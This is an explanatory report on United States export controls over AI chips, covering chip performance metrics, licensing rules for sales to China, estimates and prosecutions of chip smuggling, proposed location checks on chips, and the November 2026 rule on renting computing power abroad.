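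Customers can also encrypt their files and keep the key, so the provider can hand over only scrambled data. This works better for storage than for AI, because a model normally has to be decrypted before chips can run it.

Local operators are not always available or as good as foreign ones. Domestic companies ran projects worth only 11 percent of the investment in the study. Of all projects, 12 percent had reported delays, cancellations or other serious trouble, and the share was 30 percent in Malaysia and 25 percent in France. A government that wants a large AI data centre soon may reasonably decide to accept American legal claims. It can also bargain over them, and Richardson and colleagues expect that the US government would have to negotiate with host countries before making much use of American operators abroad.

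### From handing over data to controlling the machines

A warrant under the CLOUD Act makes a company preserve or disclose information. It does not let prosecutors stop a training run or decide who may rent the company's chips. If the Malaysian data centre in the worked example belonged to an American cloud company, the United States could demand the company's records about the Chinese developer, and perhaps copies of files the developer had stored there. The United States would need a different law to make the company refuse the developer as a customer.

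Even with such a law, operators differ greatly in how much they control. A cloud company that rents out its own servers can usually close an account from its headquarters. A company that only maintains the building and the power supply may have no way into its tenants' machines, though it can switch them off. The study counts both as operators, so the 48 percent includes companies that could do very different things if a government gave them an order.

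The host state can also forbid local staff to obey a foreign order, or take over the building. The United States could punish the parent company for disobeying, but could not shut down the servers itself. Richardson and colleagues similarly distinguish a legal claim from actual control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. These problems were small for emails, because Microsoft's staff could fetch the Dublin files remotely without the Irish authorities knowing. Cutting off a large customer in the middle of a training run would be much harder to do unnoticed.

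When the United States uses its authority over an operator, it also gives customers a reason to avoid American operators. A foreign government or company that fears American orders can choose another operator next time. China has also passed laws that require its own companies to hand over data wherever they store it. However, changing operators does not change who designs the chips. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs.

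## Selling AI chips: United States controls on the supply of hardware

A large AI data centre nearly always needs American-designed chips, no matter who runs it. Since October 2022 the United States has used that dependence to limit China's access to the best ones. People cannot copy chips as they copied encryption software, but smugglers have taken many into China. In 2026 China also began rejecting chips that the US government had approved for sale.

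### Why so few companies can make an AI chip

Nvidia's dominance in chip design comes partly from software. Programmers have built AI tools on its CUDA platform since 2007, and a customer who switches to another company's chips has to rework code that already runs. A leading-edge chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and engineers need long practice to raise the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. TSMC has the most orders, so it can spread the cost over more chips and learn fastest how to raise the yield. ASML took about two decades to turn its most advanced lithography into a working product, using parts from suppliers that also have few rivals.

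An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins memory and processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments might verify an agreement on AI, finds no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield. It also argues that a factory for the most advanced chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. A government could therefore count new chips as they leave a handful of factories, but tracking them afterwards is much harder.

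### How American law follows a chip made in Taiwan

An ordinary export rule covers goods that leave the country, but most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to some goods that have never been in the United States. It covers a foreign-made item if the maker produced it directly with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. In 2020 the United States used a version of the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In October 2022 it added a version for advanced computing chips bound for China. Advanced chip factories all use some American machines or design software, so the rule can apply to nearly any AI chip, even one designed by a foreign company.

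TSMC obeys US chip controls because it would otherwise risk losing American machines, spare parts and software, as well as its biggest customers. The United States cannot send officers into a Taiwanese factory to enforce the controls, but it can give orders to the American companies that supply TSMC or buy from it.

During the Cold War, the United States relied more on agreement with its allies. From about 1950 to 1994 they coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris. Any member could block an exception to the controls, but each country enforced them itself, and a seller could lie about what it was shipping. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, after describing them to Japanese officials as a simpler model. The sale became public only in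 1987. False paperwork is as much of a problem for chip controls today. The foreign direct product rule means the United States needs fewer partners now, although it still had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own sales of chipmaking machines.

### Measuring a chip

American rules measure a chip's computing power as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

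MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

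Nvidia rates the main version of its H100 chip at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately. That is 494.5 MacTOPS, so the TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip runs twice as fast but each operation counts for half as much.

The table applies the formula to other chips. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, matters for the January 2026 rule.

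| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The October 2022 rule covered chips only if they had the equivalent of a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then legally sold the A800 and H800 in China, which had fast processors but slower connections. A year later BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, dropped the connection test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a weak processor but fast memory. BIS required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales again in July.

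### From the destination to the buyer's headquarters

Under the 2022 rule, an exporter needed a licence to send a listed chip to China, but not to sell the same chip to a Chinese company for a subsidiary's data centre in Singapore. In October 2023 BIS added a rule that took effect on 17 November. Wherever the data centre was, exporters now needed a licence to supply these chips to any company whose own or ultimate parent's headquarters was in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

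This requirement became harder to follow in 2025. In January, the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of it into a new worldwide licensing system, and in May BIS announced that it would not enforce that system. Some exporters were unsure whether the headquarters rule still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. The guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

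The Chinese developer in the worked example would therefore struggle to get a licence for chips in a Malaysian data centre of its own. The Singapore company that runs the example's data centre passes the headquarters test and can buy the chips. BIS separately addressed whether the company may rent them to the developer in a rule of November 2026. Sellers also have more to do under the headquarters test, because a buyer's ultimate owner is much harder to check than a delivery address.

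### What the January 2026 rule allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to review applications to sell advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", so applicants could expect a refusal. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, and *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is just under both limits, and the B200 exceeds both.

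To qualify for this review, an exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The total TPP of a product that it exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the total that American customers have received since the product went on sale there.
- Chinese orders may not delay American ones or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- The chips may not go to military users or uses, and the buyer must have procedures to keep such users from reaching the chips remotely.
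- An independent American laboratory must test each shipment in the United States, although it may test a sample.

For a single product, the cap allows one chip for China for every two sold in the United States, so it rises with American sales. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

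The change covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through American territory on their way to China. This route makes American testing possible. It also lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they enter the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

The presumption of denial still applies to Chinese companies' purchases for data centres abroad. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting an H200 for Shanghai than for its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. This difference is hard to defend if the aim is to keep chips where American officials might inspect them, because Malaysia is more likely than China to cooperate.

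Some of the conditions would be very difficult to check. For example, if a Chinese cloud company buys the chips, the exporter must verify that the company will not give undisclosed users model weights trained on those chips without BIS's permission. The chips and the weights will be in China, where American officials have no power to search. BIS's main sanction is to refuse the next licence.

### What China has bought

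In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing figures that the government normally keeps secret. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), also a Reuters report, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese customers between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. Of the approved chips, 272,000 (31 percent) were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. That list is separate from the January rule's ban on military users, and being on it evidently did not prevent a company from receiving licensed chips.

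Far fewer chips arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, described the shipments so far as "very few". Several large Chinese internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each. In mid-November Nvidia reported that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. It said it had since stopped shipping them but did not say why.

Around 600,000 more H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales for the quarter. At roughly $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Most of the Hong Kong stock therefore cannot be part of those sales, and it is unclear who had paid for it.

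### How many chips reached China illegally?

Diversion happens when controlled goods reach a buyer who was not allowed to have them. With AI chips, a company outside China typically buys servers, supposedly for its own use, and middlemen then sell them to Chinese customers. The most detailed estimate of the scale is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, so one B200 counts as a little over two H100s.

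Epoch AI made two separate estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. The first started with twelve alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that the authorities and the press notice between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, with a middle value of 25 percent. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

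For the other estimate, which was based on the Chinese market, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). After adding an allowance for buyers who do not use dealers, it got about 700,000 chips. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would amount to about a third of the computing power in China.

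*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by CNAS, another Washington think tank, had already estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended that estimate to 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the results, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
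| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they share sources. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method and several of its numbers for the dealer estimate. The case evidence also depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for 89 percent of the 282,000, and no court has tested the allegations in either. Nobody knows the detection rate, so Epoch AI based its guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

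Customs records offer a more independent check on the scale of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This sixfold difference is large, even though two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit. It is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone. The total amount smuggled is very uncertain, but it is unlikely to have been trivial.

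### Prosecutions and the missing Megaspeed chips

In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals living in California with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged shipments began in October 2022, the month of the first controls, and lasted almost three years. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over servers worth more than $300 million. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for a technical check on chips, describes both cases and notes that investigators had to reconstruct the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

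In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth reaching China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that that company sent on most of what it ordered.

American prosecutors can charge the people and companies at the start of these routes. They can do very little about sellers in China, where selling export-controlled chips is not illegal. In the countries along the way, they depend on governments such as Singapore's, which in 2025 charged three people with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers. BIS also has limited resources. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit in just three reported cases, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget of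 $55 million.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became the best-known suspected case of chip diversion. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion with their servers. When Nvidia took inventory at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not see. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

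On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions about Megaspeed before the Senate Banking Committee. He had resigned in November, partly over an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, but Nvidia had since reinstated him. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect the former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang told the senators that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had never given her sensitive information.

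*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and attributed the smuggling to the customers of its customers' customers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. Data centres often leave new servers in their boxes for weeks or months, and Huang said Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

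Huang's account helps Nvidia because it puts the blame on people Nvidia never dealt with, but it also describes a real weakness of the controls. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls assume someone can verify who is using a chip after its sale, yet the rules provide no way to do this. Nvidia could punish Megaspeed by refusing further sales, but it could not make Megaspeed open its boxes.

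### Could a chip report where it is?

One remedy is to verify where chips are. In a "ping" check, a trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

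A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. The check can therefore raise false alarms about honest owners, but a smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip to pass. The smuggler could also leave the chip disconnected. If a chip fails to respond, that would be a good reason to send an inspector, but a chip in a box at a legitimate data centre would not respond either. Even a confirmed location in China would not bring the chip back. It would mainly help investigators trace the sale sooner and identify the buyer who broke the rules.

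The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on covered chips that are exported. The mechanism could use pings, but on-site inspections or statements from the owner might also be enough. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in March 2026. By late November, negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. Another bipartisan bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls on chip exports.

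The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the checks were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff never put this in writing. Still, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had already built location verification technology.

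The bill's effect depends partly on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a reader with no legal training, notes that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections. It does not require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner who knew the date could move or borrow chips beforehand. If the department chose only this option, a company like Megaspeed might pass inspection.

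More ambitious proposals would have a chip count its own calculations and stop at a limit. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough chips. He also warns that governments have limited time, because these proposals work only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

### Chinese chips and Beijing's import limits

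The controls are less effective if China can make good enough chips itself. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, reportedly performed about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of about 12,500, roughly four-fifths that of Nvidia's H100. By then, however, Nvidia had moved on to chips with more than twice the H100's TPP. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private analysts thought this estimate was much too low, partly because Huawei had obtained a stock of processors made by TSMC. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

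If Kessler was right, Huawei's output in 2025 was equivalent to about 160,000 H100s, a third of Epoch AI's estimate of what was smuggled into China that year. If Huawei met its target for 2026, its output that year would be equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, close to the smuggling estimate for 2025. However, rated speed overstates how useful these chips are, because Nvidia's software is more mature. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips.

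Chinese chip factories still rely on foreign equipment. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, which aims to align allied countries' controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said that China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Mast was promoting the bill, and Huawei was already selling AI chips, but China does depend on foreign tools for the most advanced production, where ASML's best machines have no Chinese equivalent on the market.

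China has restricted imports of chips that the United States allows companies to sell there. It discouraged purchases of the H20 after the United States allowed them again in July 2025, and it approves H200 imports only case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips each company has an American licence to buy must stay outside mainland China. Chinese companies already want more computing power than they can get, and the restrictions worsen that shortage. They also guarantee customers for Huawei and its domestic rivals, which need large orders to improve their manufacturing yields.

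Beijing's policy undermines a US argument for selling chips to China. Nvidia has long argued that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That dependence would let the United States cut off their supply later. Beijing appears to have recognized this and decided to accept fewer chips now to avoid this dependence.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Sceptics argue that the controls mainly led Chinese engineers to become more efficient. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, after two years of controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that within a week DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and that Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a day.

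Supporters of the controls reply that DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, which have slower chip-to-chip connections and which Nvidia could sell in China until late 2023. In their view, R1 showed a gap in the 2022 rule but was little evidence about the stricter rule that replaced it. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

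Prices give conflicting evidence about how scarce the chips are in China. Smuggled servers could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and customers would not pay that if they had good alternatives. But a *Financial Times* report from September 2024, which CNAS cites, found that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Both could be true if small numbers of chips were easy to find but the huge clusters needed to train leading models were not.

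The strongest evidence that the controls matter is the difference in total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI puts the total from the leading chip designers at 20 million. The central estimate for China is about 14 percent of that figure, which is very little for a country with its wealth and number of engineers. American companies might have outspent Chinese ones anyway, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the controls. But Chinese companies have been willing to break the law and pay a premium for chips, which suggests that they would have bought many more if they could.

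The answer also depends on what the controls are for. A country with a seventh of the computing power can still train capable models, especially as methods improve, so a sales ban was never likely to keep China from building useful AI. A ban is more likely to limit how many large experiments Chinese companies can run at once and how many users they can serve. Even those limits have a gap, because Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres abroad, and ChinaTalk's total includes a large amount of it.

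## Renting AI chips abroad: the remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia or Japan, and use them over the internet. The United States has now restricted these rentals by requiring suppliers to get a licence before they send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

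### Why renting did not count as exporting

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS understood an export to mean shipping hardware abroad or sending software there, for example by offering it for download. A cloud customer receives neither, because she sends a program and data to a distant machine and gets the results back.

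That distinction works well for something like an aircraft engine, which is of little use to a person who doesn't have it. But an AI developer can use chips remotely to train a model, then download the model weights to its own country when the training run ends.

Chinese companies began to use this gap soon after the first chip controls. The speech recognition company iFlytek could not buy Nvidia's A100 but rented access to it through third parties, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*. Later rentals involved newer chips and more of them:

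- In Indonesia, the telecoms company Indosat bought servers with about 2,300 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that they were for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up.
- In Japan, much of a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka served Tencent, the *Financial Times* reported in December 2025. The operator, Datasection, had previously been a marketing data company.
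- In Malaysia, a subsidiary of Megaspeed called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore. The *New York Times* report of this appears in Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

None of these arrangements required taking a chip into China. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told the House that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the export rules, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

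There was also a case for tolerating rentals. If Chinese companies were going to get computing power anyway, the United States might prefer that they rent it from an operator in Japan rather than buy smuggled servers. The operator can cut off a customer's access, which nobody outside China can do once the chips are in Shenzhen. This argument depends on operators knowing who their customers are and being willing to cut them off.

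### What a compute provider can see and do

In 2024 Heim, Fist and colleagues published *Governing Through the Cloud*, which proposes using compute providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. A provider would secure its machines and its customers' models against theft, and record information about its largest customers. It would also verify what those customers were doing, for example by checking that a training run was no bigger than the customer had declared. If a customer broke the rules, the provider would limit or end its access.

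Providers already have much of the necessary information because they record each customer's chip use for billing. They also know how the chips are connected, which matters because training a large model requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. Providers normally cannot see a customer's data or code, and many customers would leave if providers could.

The proposal only partly meets Kraakman's conditions for a good gatekeeper. A provider can easily notice a customer that rents thousands of chips, but the customer may be able to replace the provider. If one country makes its cloud companies question their customers, a developer can go to a provider in another country, or split its work between several providers so that none of them sees a large customer.

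In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The cloud companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later. The rule would not have covered a Singapore company that rented out its own servers, even if every chip in them was American.

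The chip rule of January 2026 collected similar information through export applications. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company applying to export chips such as the H200 to China has to list the buyer's remote users who are in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. But this requirement applied to the newly permitted sales to China, so it did not cover a data centre in Osaka.

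### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had meanwhile been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can regulate, alongside exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS could then require a licence before a foreigner used a controlled chip over the internet, even though the chip stayed where it was.

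An earlier version of the bill passed the House in 2024 as part of a larger package of bills on China but stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Lawler introduced the current bill in April 2025. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee, according to the unofficial bill tracker congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). As of mid-November, the Senate had not passed it.

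The Senate version, S. 3519, is sponsored by Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, so party politics doesn't explain the delay. The opposition comes from industry groups and foreign governments, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as wary of giving Washington such broad authority over a service that crosses borders. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

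Supporters wanted a new law because it was unclear whether BIS already had the power to control rentals. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes "what many perceive to be a gap" in the agency's authority. The November rule avoids this doubt by regulating chips, which BIS clearly can control.

### A licence that depends on the customer

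The government made the rule public on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS issued the 132-page rule without asking for comments beforehand (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterwards. The text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order changed the official term. The new term does not limit the rule to systems more capable than people.

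The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked to the press on this unusual arrangement. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed.

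Under the main requirement of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the unit of chip performance used in the earlier controls. BIS will consider each application on its merits, so the rule is not a ban.

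The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the bureau (BIS) already applied a parent-company test to sales. The new rule extends the test to the chip recipient's customers. In the worked example, the Singapore operator passes the test, but its supplier must now also ask about the Chinese developer that will rent the chips.

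Several provisions make the requirement harder to avoid. According to law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work between "linked data centers", which are sites connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The operator also cannot use the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts.

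The rule also covers chips that are already in place. Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local banks and a year later rents them to a Chinese AI company. American export law treats a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. The data centre's owner or operator would therefore need a licence before the Chinese company could exceed the limit, even if the data centre had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American supplier.

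Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", meaning BIS may stop them from buying more chips. According to Wiley, American export controls did not prevent data centres from offering these customers remote access before the rule. But Morrison Foerster warns that the new text contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments, so some operators may face questions about past rentals.

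Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to a company like ByteDance, which needs many chips to run TikTok. But the same chips can also train a language model, so operators can't rely on a customer's description of its business, and someone has to check how the customer uses the chips.

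The rule therefore uses controls on physical chips to restrict remote access according to the nationality of the customer's parent company. The United States claims authority over a server in Osaka because of the American technology in its chips, and uses that authority to decide which customers the Japanese owner may serve without a licence. The rule covers a German company with a Chinese parent, but not a Chinese engineer working for a German company.

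The new controls apply to overseas data centres, so they do not cover chips that never leave the United States. BIS did not declare that renting chips is an export. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia receives no hardware, and the 2009 opinion still seems to protect that arrangement. The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to regulate it.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

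Dividing the limit by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data centre can provide to the affected customers without a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

If we count each Blackwell chip as a B200, the reported rentals were about seven times the limit for the Jakarta cluster and about 45 times for the Osaka cluster.

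At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17, whichever chips provide it. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that a training run uses 40 percent of this peak. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

A run of 10^26 operations, the size at which a 2023 presidential order required American developers to report to the government, would need about 43 times as much computing and would take more than ten years on 760 H100s.

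But 760 chips are enough to train a good model. DeepSeek reported that the main training of V3, the model underlying R1, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A customer renting 760 chips could do that in about five months. DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips, so the limit would have slowed such a project but not stopped it.

The limit will also allow more capable models each year as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only a sixth of the operations to reach the same ability a year later. The table shows how large a run would have to be with today's methods to match a 90-day run at the limit. The middle column assumes slower progress.

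| When the run takes place | Efficiency rises threefold a year | Efficiency rises sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| In one year | 7.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| In two years | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| In three years | 6.3 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

At the sixfold rate, a run at the limit would match one of today's 10^26 runs after about 2.1 years, around the end of 2028. At the threefold rate, that would happen after 3.4 years, in the spring of 2030.

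These dates depend on the customer using its whole allowance for one training run and knowing the improved methods, which leading companies often keep secret. The gains from those methods also have to be as large for runs of this size as for bigger ones. But the limit applies to the chips a customer can use at one time, not to how long it keeps them, so a customer that ran the same chips for a full year would do about four times as many operations and reach the 10^26 level roughly nine months earlier. Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek largely did, can also nearly double the speed.

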